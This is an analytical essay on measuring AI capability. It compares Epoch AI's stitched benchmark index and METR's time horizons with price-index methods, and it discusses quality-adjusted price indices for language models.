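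Perfect scores cause a different problem because the new method describes the noise in scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 100%. Epoch AI therefore records a perfect score as 99.9%. Scores of 99.9% and 99.99% are practically the same under least squares but quite different under a beta distribution, because the odds of success are 999 to 1 at 99.9% and 9,999 to 1 at 99.99%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of value affects the index.

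Fitting all models and benchmarks together gives each model a single capability, so, as with a multilateral price index such as GEKS, the difference between two models can't depend on which third model they are compared through. The fit ignores release dates, just as GEKS needs no natural order for countries. It also shares a drawback with GEKS, because indirect evidence can override a direct comparison. In Epoch AI's earlier data, GPT-5 at high effort beat GPT-5 at medium effort on both OTIS Mock AIME (91% to 87%) and FrontierMath (27% to 25%), but its ECI was slightly lower (149.63 to 150).

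### Why two models sit at 130 and 150

The benchmark scores don't fully determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every discrimination is halved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, the commonsense test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The current method instead sets the sum of the difficulties to 0 and the geometric mean of the discriminations to 1.

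Epoch AI then rescales the published scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. A price index needs only one fixed value, usually 100 in a base year, because it has a true zero, but the ECI needs two because its zero and its unit are both arbitrary. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean 15% more capability than 130, and whether equal differences represent equal improvements depends on the assumed S-shaped curve.

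The choice of reference models also affects the published uncertainty. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty because they are fixed by convention. Every other model's interval describes the uncertainty in its position relative to those two.

### What replaces spending weights

The fit gives some benchmarks more influence than others, even though nobody assigns them weights. Each benchmark score implies a capability for the model, and least squares in effect averages these estimates, weighting each by the square of its curve's slope at that point. For a model with an ECI of 145.4, ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as WeirdML, because (0.21 / 0.08)² = 6.9. For a model with an ECI of 170, WeirdML counts about 50 times as much as ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI is nearly saturated, with an expected score of 99%.

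The weights therefore shift automatically towards harder benchmarks as models improve. A chained price index also updates its weights, but it does so because buyers have changed what they spend money on. ARC-AGI would keep the same weight even if everyone stopped caring about abstract puzzles.

Stitching benchmarks into one scale is close to the stochastic approach of Jevons and Edgeworth, who treated price changes as noisy readings of one inflation rate. Theil later weighted the readings by spending, but the stitched scale has no equivalent weights. It also has no equivalent of the product test, which requires a price index and a quantity index to multiply to the observed change in spending, because there is no observed total that a set of capabilities has to match.

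Weighting by precision makes sense if the benchmarks all measure the same thing, and some evidence suggests they do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. Pairs from different categories correlated nearly as strongly (0.68) as pairs from the same category (0.79). In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the fitted curves explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, though the curves had been fitted to those same scores.

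The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. People differ from models even more than models differ from each other. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on hard science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can produce both orderings, so the paper uses four. The ECI may therefore work well only while models keep improving at most things together.

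Splitting a component changes the weights, as it does in other composite indices. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that a benchmark split into two similar halves has roughly twice the influence it would have as a single benchmark. The current list has separate entries for FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and its Tier 4, and for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Whether each pair counts as one test or two depends partly on how its makers packaged it.

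Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, each using only benchmarks from that field. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 is unusually good at mathematics. But Epoch AI warns that these indices can't show which field is progressing faster in the long run, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Food and clothing price indices don't have this limitation, because prices in both are measured in money.

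### How new results change old scores

The hand-worked link shows how a model's estimated capability can change without a retest. Suppose the new benchmark's discrimination is first set to 1, which gives the newer model a capability of 4. Someone then runs the second bridging model, and its score of 12% changes the discrimination to 2. This lowers the newer model's capability to 3.5, although its own benchmark score is still 73%.

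Defining the scale by two models' scores creates another source of revisions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a raw capability of 1.81, OpenAI's o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 gives o3 a score of 146.7. If new results raised GPT-5's raw capability to 2.75 and changed nothing else, GPT-5 would stay at 150 by definition, but o3 would fall to 144.9. Scores for models other than GPT-5 would change in proportion to their distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a model with a raw capability of 3.65 would fall from 173.8 to 169.1. Changing the base year of a price index, by contrast, multiplies every value by the same number, so it doesn't affect growth rates.

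A model's published ECI score can change. In Epoch AI's earlier data, o3 and o1, both at high effort, scored 144.25 and 140.65. A later Epoch AI table puts o3 at 147.06 and o1 at 142.67, while o1-mini barely changed. Some of the increase may come from the rule that combines a model's best scores across settings. The GPT-5 reference point also changed. One of the index's developers explained in the comments on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that, at launch, 150 was the score of GPT-5 at medium effort.

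This is the extension problem, which price statisticians usually solve by splicing each new month onto the published series. A stitched scale could similarly fix the difficulty and discrimination of some established benchmarks, called anchor benchmarks, and use them to place new models. Epoch AI's mathematics and software indices already take all their benchmark parameters from the general index and re-estimate only the models' capabilities.

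Freezing the parameters would also preserve early mistakes. When a hard benchmark is new, most models score near zero on it, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the fit then probably overestimates its difficulty. Middling scores from later models correct the error, but only if the benchmark's parameters can still change. Statistical agencies have a strong reason not to revise consumer price indices, because pensions and contracts depend on them. There is less reason to avoid revising the ECI, as long as anyone comparing two scores takes both from the same release.

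### Benchmarks that nobody uses any more

When a product is no longer sold, a matched-model index drops it from later comparisons but keeps its old prices in earlier ones. The ECI treats saturated benchmarks in much the same way. GSM8K, MMLU and WinoGrande stay in the data and help place models from 2023, but provide little information about the latest models.

Missing benchmark scores are easier to fill in than missing prices. A price statistician has to estimate what a discontinued phone would cost today, but anyone with the questions can run an old benchmark on a new model, or a new benchmark on an old model if its developer still offers it. The extra scores don't necessarily link the two benchmarks well, because the new model may get everything right on the old benchmark and the old model everything wrong on the new one. Models of intermediate capability provide the best links, so testers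 need to run them on both benchmarks before developers withdraw them.

Developers sometimes replace a benchmark with a corrected version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) announced a second version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems. Models ranked similarly on the new version but scored higher. The index treats the two versions as separate benchmarks with their own difficulties, and if a model has scores on both, the index uses only the one from the newer version. A price statistician would likewise not treat a redesigned product as identical to the old one.

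### One model, two test setups

A price comparison assumes that a product is sold on the same terms in both periods. If a shop starts including free delivery, the same sofa at the same price is a better deal. A benchmark score also depends on the test conditions, such as the instructions given to the model, the time it has to think and the software that lets it use tools.

Suppose a puzzle benchmark has the same discrimination as ARC-AGI, 0.21. With the standard setup, model A scores 70% and model B scores 80%. Model A's developer then writes software adapted to model A, which raises its score to 100%.

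Judged by this test alone, model A is 4 points above the benchmark's difficulty in the standard setup, and model B is 7 points above it. In the adapted setup, model A is 33 points above it, with its perfect score recorded as 99.9%. Model A moves from 3 points behind model B to 26 points ahead, though neither model changed. Other benchmarks would reduce the effect on a published index but not remove it.

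The 100% shows what model A can do with suitable software, but the 70% is the score to use for comparing it with model B on equal terms. Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across settings to capture the upper end of what it can do. Here, that rule would compare model A's 100% with model B's 80%, and part of model A's lead would reflect the work that went into its software.

Differences in setup are common and often hard to trace. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but can't say which ones, because testers often don't publish their instructions to the model. It uses consistent setups for the benchmarks it runs itself, but it runs only 13 of the 59.

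## Are equal steps on a stitched scale equal improvements?

People who use the Epoch index to measure the speed of progress assume that a point stands for the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI finds that the top score among ordinary language models rose by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If a point near the top of the scale stands for less improvement than one near the bottom, progress among reasoning models may not be faster.

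### What the curve contributes

Gregory Lewis argues that the sizes of the steps come from the assumed S-shaped curve, not from the benchmark scores. Suppose three models score 50%, 73% and 95% on one benchmark. The scores put the models in order, but we need a curve to convert the scores into distances between models, and many curves would work.

| Assumed curve | Gain from 50% to 73% | Gain from 73% to 95% | Second gain divided by first |
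|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| 1 − exp(−eˣ), which approaches 100% quickly | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.30 |
| Logistic, as in the Epoch index | 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| exp(−e⁻ˣ), which approaches 100% slowly | 0.79 | 1.81 | 2.30 |

Adding more benchmarks seems to help, because the index assumes that all of them have the same curve apart from its position and steepness. Lewis accepts that, given this assumption, the fit can tell faster progress apart from a change in the benchmarks. But the same fit can also be written on a different scale. Let S = e^C be a model's strength and T = e^D a benchmark's toughness. The formula for the expected score then becomes

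score = S^α / (S^α + T^α)

Both versions predict the same scores, so no benchmark result can distinguish them. Yet if a series of models improves in equal steps from C = 1 to 2 to 3, its strength grows exponentially, from 2.7 to 7.4 to 20.1. We could relabel capability with any other increasing function, as long as we rewrote the curves to match. Without a reason to prefer the logistic version, the scores determine capability only up to an order-preserving transformation.

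Lewis considers two solutions. One is to let each benchmark have its own increasing curve, which is more realistic, but the scale can then only rank models. The other is to use only benchmarks with equal discrimination. A point of capability then adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every benchmark, which gives the point a definite meaning. But the point measures success on benchmark questions, and how that relates to being good at, for example, mathematics remains unknown.

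*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* defends the S-curve by noting that benchmark scores tend to follow one as developers use more computing power and as time passes, which is a good reason to expect the formula to fit. However, if scores follow an S-curve over time, using that curve to define capability makes capability rise in a straight line over time. The paper does find that the frontier rises in a straight line, by 0.55 raw units a year, even though the fit uses no dates. This is a real regularity in the scores, but it isn't independent evidence that capability itself has grown steadily.

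Lewis also reports that models' index values correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks. Ranks are a poor measure of the speed of progress because they depend on how often developers release models. A company that split one big upgrade into a hundred small releases would raise the top rank by 100 instead of 1. The index has this fault to a much lesser degree, and Lewis acknowledges that any fairly evenly spread set of values would correlate well with its ranks. The correlation is still a warning that a chart of the index could look convincing even if the sizes of its steps carried little information.

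Lizka Vaintrob's objection begins with the units of the individual benchmarks. A rise of 20 percentage points on FrontierMath's 300 problems means 60 more correct answers. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. Vaintrob doubts that combining many benchmarks would cancel out such distortions, because the people who design benchmarks face similar pressures. Twenty benchmarks that show the same trend might amount to only three independent pieces of evidence.

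### Measuring capability in human time

Vaintrob is more comfortable with measures that have natural units, such as the time horizon. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve, which Lewis writes as

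P(success) = σ(α(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time people need for a task and h is the model's time horizon. This is the formula behind the Epoch index, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. But METR gets the difficulty of a task from human working time, and Epoch AI infers the difficulty of a benchmark from the models' scores. Time has a true zero, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task.

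The choice of scale can reverse a comparison. The table combines index values with horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| | Epoch index | Time horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 3.5 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 150.0 | 320 |
| Gain from GPT-4 to o3 | 20.9 | 117.5 |
| Gain from o3 to Opus 4.5 | 2.9 | 199 |

GPT-4, o3 and Opus 4.5 rank in the same order on both scales. On the index, the gain from GPT-4 to o3 is seven times the gain from o3 to Opus 4.5, but in minutes the first gain is smaller than the second.

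The scales differ because the index is close to a logarithm of the time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits the horizon as h = exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is raw capability, so each unit of C multiplies the horizon by about 40. On the published scale, the horizon doubles about every 4.5 points. If the frontier gains the same number of points every year, its horizon grows exponentially. The relationship is fairly tight, with an R² of 0.85 on models left out of the fit, so the straight line on one chart and the steep curve on the other largely show the same progress.

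### Is an hour a unit of capability?

An exponential rise in the time horizon would mean an exponential rise in capability only if capability were proportional to the horizon. Lewis thinks that assumption leads to absurd results. On the figures he uses, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, has a horizon of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. These estimates are uncertain, but Lewis finds the same pattern between earlier models.

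He suggests that the exponential growth comes from measuring tasks by how long they take people. In studies of human test-takers, the time someone needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty relative to their ability. A doctoral student might need an hour for an exam question that would take an amateur weeks of study, but few would conclude that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. So if the difficulty of the tasks AI models can do rose steadily, their horizons would grow exponentially.

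A task's length also depends on who does it. Lewis cites METR's finding that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as contractors on tasks from METR's codebase. If the engineers were ten times as fast on every task, timing them instead of contractors would divide every model's horizon by ten and leave the ratios between models unchanged. If their advantage were larger on long tasks, the ratios would change too.

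The post *How to game the METR plot* objects that the assumed logistic curve almost guarantees the exponential trend once models answer more tasks correctly. Lewis finds that about 6 extra percentage points on METR's tasks correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The spacing of the tasks explains this. Suppose a suite has equal numbers of tasks lasting 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes, and a model reliably solves everything up to some length. Each extra 20 percentage points then doubles the length of the longest task it can solve. But the task lengths come from how long people took, and models could have failed short and long tasks equally often, so it is a finding about models that they fail the long ones more often.

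The choice of tasks still matters, as the choice of basket does for a price index. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. It now describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

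Adding more tasks of the same kind would not be enough to measure longer horizons. METR (2026) points out that most projects that take people months involve collaboration, whereas its own tasks are self-contained. Reasonable people could extend the suite in different ways and get quite different trends.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The dispute over units matters most for the apparent acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI first found it by fitting two connected straight lines to the top scores from late 2021 to the end of 2025. The slope rose in April 2024 from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a speed-up with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times. The interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, just before the first reasoning models came out.

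Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried eight kinds of trend on four measures and judged each by how well it predicted later results. On three measures (the index, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. In Epoch AI's newer data, the two lines are 4.7 points apart on the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Connected lines can't show a jump, which may be why the earlier analysis dated the change too early.

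The fourth measure, a version of WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts per problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. The other three measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other skills may not have sped up as much.

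Lewis proposes that the tests changed along with the models. Many of the benchmarks released since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. Their discrimination averages about 1.5 times that of older benchmarks, or about twice if the fit has no penalty on large values.

Sharper discrimination does not by itself inflate the index. A rise from 27% to 73% implies a gain of 2 units of capability if the discrimination is 1, but only 1.3 if it is 1.5. However, the penalty may cause the fit to underestimate the discrimination, which would inflate the index. If the new benchmarks are twice as sharp as the old ones and the fit estimates them to be only 1.5 times as sharp, it exaggerates recent gains by about a third relative to earlier ones. Correcting for that would reduce Epoch AI's original speed-up from 1.85 times to roughly 1.4. But estimates without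 a penalty are noisier, so they are not necessarily more accurate.

A change in the mix of skills could matter more. Suppose models' knowledge improves by 6 points a year, while their reasoning improves by 6 points a year before 2024 and 14 afterwards. Benchmarks that weight the two skills equally would show progress rising from 6 to 10 points a year. Benchmarks that give reasoning a weight of 80% would show it rising from 6 to 12.4. Raising the weight on reasoning partway through would also add a jump for any model that was already stronger at reasoning. In this example, the mix of tests affects the size of the acceleration, but there would be no acceleration if reasoning had not sped up.

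Epoch AI found that the time horizon also began to grow faster in 2024, but Lewis doubts that this is independent confirmation, because METR's suite also joins different kinds of tests. Roughly the easiest quarter of the suite consists mostly of very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks with many steps. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step task 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 61% of the time. The same improvement therefore adds one point on a single-step test and about 25 points on the 50-step task, so scores could start to rise faster as models move from the short tasks to the long ones.

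Lewis finds a bend at about that point. He also describes an odd result that fits his explanation. Editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on every short task it failed lowers its estimated time horizon by about 25%. One curve has to fit both short and long tasks, and perfect results on the short ones make it steeper, so it drops to 50% success at a shorter task length.

Better data could help distinguish between the two explanations. Testers could run models from before and after 2024 on the same set of tasks, which should vary widely in difficulty and include many that have little to do with mathematics or programming. If progress sped up across the board, the bend should appear in those results too, and it should remain when the index is refitted without the newer reasoning benchmarks. If the tests caused the bend, it should shrink or disappear. Epoch AI says the main limit on its analysis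 is the shortage of benchmarks that span enough model generations.

Even that experiment would not settle which curve to use. The line for ordinary models runs from 123 to 136 points and the one for reasoning models from 137 to 162, so they cover different stretches of the scale. If we counted each point above 137 as 6/14 of a point, both lines would have the same slope and every model would keep its rank. The order of the models is therefore no reason to prefer Epoch AI's scale. That scale does describe the data more simply, because the relabelling would put a kink in the curve of every benchmark that spans 137.

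### A shifting axis

Putting models on one scale also assumes that the scale measures the same thing throughout. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested this by calculating the share of variation in models' scores that the first principal component captures. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the share fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% among seven models from the following six months, and to 64% among four models released after that.

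The last figure is very weak evidence. With four models, the share could not fall below a third even if the scores were random, and Krakauer treats the apparent second component as unconfirmed. Some of the tests were also close to saturation by then, so there was less real variation for a common component to capture. An analysis with five tests and seven models in each period is better evidence for the earlier part of the decline. In that analysis, the share fell from 92% to 77% before the first reasoning models came out. Krakauer attributes this fall to developers specialising in different ways.

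Pooling the models hides most of this. Across all 22 models with complete results on the four tests, the first component accounts for 93% of the variation, largely because early models do badly on every test and later ones do well. Removing each test's straight-line trend over time lowers the share to 81%. The first component therefore separates model generations better than it separates models released in the same year.

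The four-axis version of the Epoch index scores every model separately on abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out scores better than a single axis does. But only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and repeated runs at first produced different sets of axes. To get a stable answer, its builders had to assume that more expert groups of people are at least as good at every skill as less expert ones, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on older ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently.

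On these axes, the best models score above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning but below experts on abstract puzzles. We still can't tell from the extra axes how large an improvement is, because the intervals on each axis depend on an assumed curve.

### How economists fix the unit

Economists also need a convention, such as money or a reference basket, to turn a household's ranking of baskets into ratios, so a stitched scale is not flawed just because its intervals depend on a convention.

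But the economic convention gives the number a meaning outside the model. In the bread-and-phones economy, a ratio of 1.859 means that the household would be just as happy with 1.859 copies of its earlier basket. A 10-point gain on the Epoch index has no such interpretation. Quantity indices for output also have a reference case that no benchmark index has. If every quantity rises by 5%, the Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher indices all rise by 5%. Nobody knows what it would mean for every capability of a model to rise by 5%, and adding 5% to every benchmark score would not be equivalent.

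The time horizon comes closer, because human working time could serve as the reference basket. But a two-hour task is not two one-hour tasks in the way that two baskets are twice as much of the same goods. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Doubling the length of a task changes what kind of task it is, so the unit of measurement changes along the scale.

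### Comparisons that survive a change of scale

Some claims about model generations hold however we stretch the scale, as long as the models stay in the same order, but others depend on how far apart the scale places the models.

| Claim, using Epoch AI's index data from September 2026 | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (162.5) is more capable than GPT-4 (126.2) | Order |
| The gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 is larger than the gain from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | Order, because the larger gain includes the smaller one |
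| In December 2024 the best reasoning model (142.7) was ahead of the best ordinary one (135.2) | Order and release dates |
| GPT-5 improved on o3 as much as Gemini 3 Pro improved on GPT-5 (about 3 points each) | The curve |
| The frontier sped up from 6 to 14 points a year | The curve and the mix of benchmarks |

The order of two models can depend on which benchmarks go into the index, unless one model scores at least as high as the other on every benchmark and higher on some. Such dominance is common between distant generations, since models have improved at most things together, but much less common between rivals released in the same month. Claude Fable 5 is less than a point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro on the index, and their 90% intervals overlap almost completely, so their order is uncertain.

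## Can money supply the missing unit for AI capability?

Economists turn a household's ranking of baskets of goods into ratios by measuring standards of living in money. AI models also have prices, since companies sell access to them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and charge by the token, a fragment of a word. If buyers pay twice as much for one model's tokens as for another's, that ratio might be meaningful in a way that a 10-point gap on the Epoch index is not.

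A new model usually costs about as much as the ones it surpasses, so comparing prices across years can't show how much better the new models are. Zhu finds that the average posted price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, even though the models improved a great deal. Economists can instead estimate how far the price of a fixed level of capability has fallen, and use the result as a deflator for spending on AI services. But they rely on benchmarks to determine which models are equally capable.

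### A price index built on a stitched scale

Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages. To measure quality, he fitted a stitched scale to 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. The scale works much like the Epoch index and ranks models similarly (a correlation of 0.93), but it links old and new models through ten anchor benchmarks, which Zhu fitted first. Each anchor needed at least ten scores from models released before 1 July 2024 and at least ten from models released later, and it had to separate recent models from one another.

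The price index comes from a hedonic regression like the one for computer chips, with capability in place of speed. The coefficient on capability, β, measures how steeply prices rise with capability among models on sale at the same time. Zhu ran the regression on 13 months of data at a time, kept only the price change between the last two months of each window, and chained those changes. The rolling windows let β change over time.

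Two matched-model indices each fell by 7% a year (0.07 in logs). The hedonic index fell by 40% a year (0.51 in logs, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89).

New models account for the difference. In the regression, the change in the index equals the change in the average log price minus β times the change in average capability. The average log price rose by 0.07 a year. Average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, which comes to 0.58 a year when multiplied by β, so the index fell by 0.51 a year. If buyers had paid no more for capable models than for weak ones, β would have been zero and the index would have risen by 0.07 a year.

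The fall also came in steps, with half of it in February and September 2025. In September, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini accounted for most of that month's fall, while listings already on sale in August moved the index by only 0.001. The matched-model indices miss these steps, just as the US producer price index missed improvements in Intel's chips.

With so few steps, the annual rate depends on which months are included. Starting in February 2025 instead of January lowers it to 0.43. Adding August 2026 raises it to 0.73, but in that month Zhu took prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and nearly all the listings changed. Models he could price in both July and August had a median price change of zero. He left August out, although a rule he had set beforehand would have kept it. Over the first seven months of 2026, the index did not fall.

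### Removing six suspect anchors

Random errors in capability estimates make prices appear to rise less steeply with capability than they do. Zhu handled this in three ways. In the method he chose in advance, he drew 20 plausible capabilities for each model from the range that fits its benchmark scores, ran the regression on each set and averaged the results. He drew them without using prices, so the draws flatten the relationship between price and capability and make the index change more slowly. Another method treats the best estimates as exact. A third, regression calibration, moves uncertain estimates towards the average for models that went on sale in the same month. Zhu does not know which method is right for these data.

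He also had reason to doubt the anchors. Developers themselves reported 40% of the anchor scores, compared with 19% of the scores on other benchmarks. If an old benchmark's questions have leaked into training data, recent models will score above their real capability on it. Zhu planned to compare models released before and after each benchmark was published, but seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly all the models. He therefore checked whether models of equal estimated capability scored differently on an anchor depending on their release year. Six of the nine anchors with enough data showed such differences: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, WinoGrande, HellaSwag and the school-science test ARC, which is unrelated to ARC-AGI. Leaked questions would explain this, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

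Zhu then refitted the scale without the six. The old and new rankings of 496 models correlated at 0.998, but the price index changed much more. The table shows the index's annual falls, in logs, with 95% intervals.

| Treatment of error in capability | All ten anchors | Without the six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (chosen in advance) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
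| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (0.00 to 0.71) | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Best estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

With plausible values, the difference could be due to chance. With the other methods it is clear, and it comes from β. When Zhu treated the estimates as exact, removing the anchors barely changed the average gain in capability but cut the typical β from 1.00 to 0.48. This means that a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 2.7 times as much with the anchors, but only about 1.6 times as much without them.

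The lower rates are not necessarily more accurate. The four remaining anchors (two mathematics tests, WeirdML and METR's time-horizon tasks) cover a narrower range of skills than before. Three of them also failed the comparison Zhu had originally planned, and they were the only anchors on which he could run it. The results are better evidence that the index is sensitive to the choice of anchors than that either set is sound.

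### Why a price index needs the spacing

A price index can change even when the ranking of models does not. For example, in year 1 a small model costs $2 per million tokens and a large one costs $8. In year 2 a new model also costs $2, and its capability lies between theirs. To measure how much the price of that capability has fallen, we need to know what it would have cost in year 1. The regression assumes that the logarithm of price rises linearly with capability, so its estimate of the year 1 price depends on how far the new model's capability is from that of each old model.

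| Capability of the small, new and large models | Year-1 price of the new model's capability | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | $2.83 | 29% |
| 1, 2, 3 | $4.00 | 50% |
| 1, 4, 5 | $5.66 | 65% |

The order of the models is the same in every row. The order alone shows only that the fall was between 0% and 75%. Adding a constant to every capability or doubling them all would not change the result, because β would adjust. Only the relative distances between models matter, and the assumed curve and the choice of benchmarks determine those distances.

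With more models on sale, a statistician could rely less on the straight line. If a year-1 model was exactly as capable as the new one, the statistician could use its price directly, without needing to know how capability levels are spaced. But a new model that surpasses everything on sale the year before has no such match.

This could affect official statistics. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in the consumer price index, and some economists have proposed adjusting software prices with benchmark scores. An agency that made that adjustment would have to defend its choice of anchors as well as its index formula.

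### Following the cheapest model

Another approach tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on one benchmark. This avoids the spacing problem because stretching the capability scale does not change which models score at least 75% on GPQA Diamond. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) applies this method to five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, and finds that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

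Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that in January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question, roughly 700 times less.

How fast costs fall depends on the benchmark and the score. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They also fall fastest when a level of performance is new, 75-fold a year at first but 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up.

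Other estimates vary just as widely. Epoch AI earlier tracked the price per token needed to match older models on six benchmarks, and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites a study in which the expected cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on the mathematics test MATH 500, but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024, another mathematics test.

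Someone who tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score therefore has to choose which score to track, instead of how to space the scores. Combining the results for many scores into one rate requires weights, ideally based on how much people spend on work that needs each level of performance. The method also leaves out the gain when a model first reaches a level, because there is no earlier cost to compare it with.

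### Combining many levels of quality

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, publishes an index that covers many levels at once. According to OECD's *AIKoD data*, OECD staff collect cloud companies' list prices for language models, weight the prices of input and output tokens three to one, and average each model's price across providers. They measure each model's quality by a weighted average of benchmark scores, which represent tasks ranging from school exercises to novel problems.

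The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that quality-adjusted prices of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving each year. An earlier index, from *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (2025), also covered other kinds of model, such as image generators. Zhu reports that this index fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 58% a year. Both rates are within the range of Zhu's own estimates, although the OECD used a different quality score and different periods.

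The largest figures come from *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026). Korinek and McKelvey wanted a deflator for American AI output, so they divided models into tiers by performance and found the cheapest model in each tier on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They then chained monthly Fisher indices, treating each tier as a product. A new tier enters the index only in its second month, so the index leaves out the gain from reaching it. Prices per token fell 35-fold a year. Models' answers to benchmark questions were also getting 2.2 times longer each year, so Korinek and McKelvey reduced this to 16-fold.

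They estimate that US spending on AI computing, valued at rental prices, rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. They have hardly any data on how companies divide their computing, so they assume that half goes to running models and half to research and training. The 2.4-fold rise in spending and the 16-fold fall in price imply that the real output of running models grew about 39-fold in 2025. For training, they combine a threefold rise in physical computing with better algorithms to get about ninefold growth. They estimate overall growth of 2,271% in 2025, after 2,290% in 2024.

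Even this figure depends on the choice of index formula. It is a Laspeyres quantity index, the average of the two growth rates (3,754% and 788%), weighted equally because each activity has half the spending. With the same data, the Paasche index would show growth of about 1,340% and the Fisher index about 1,750%.

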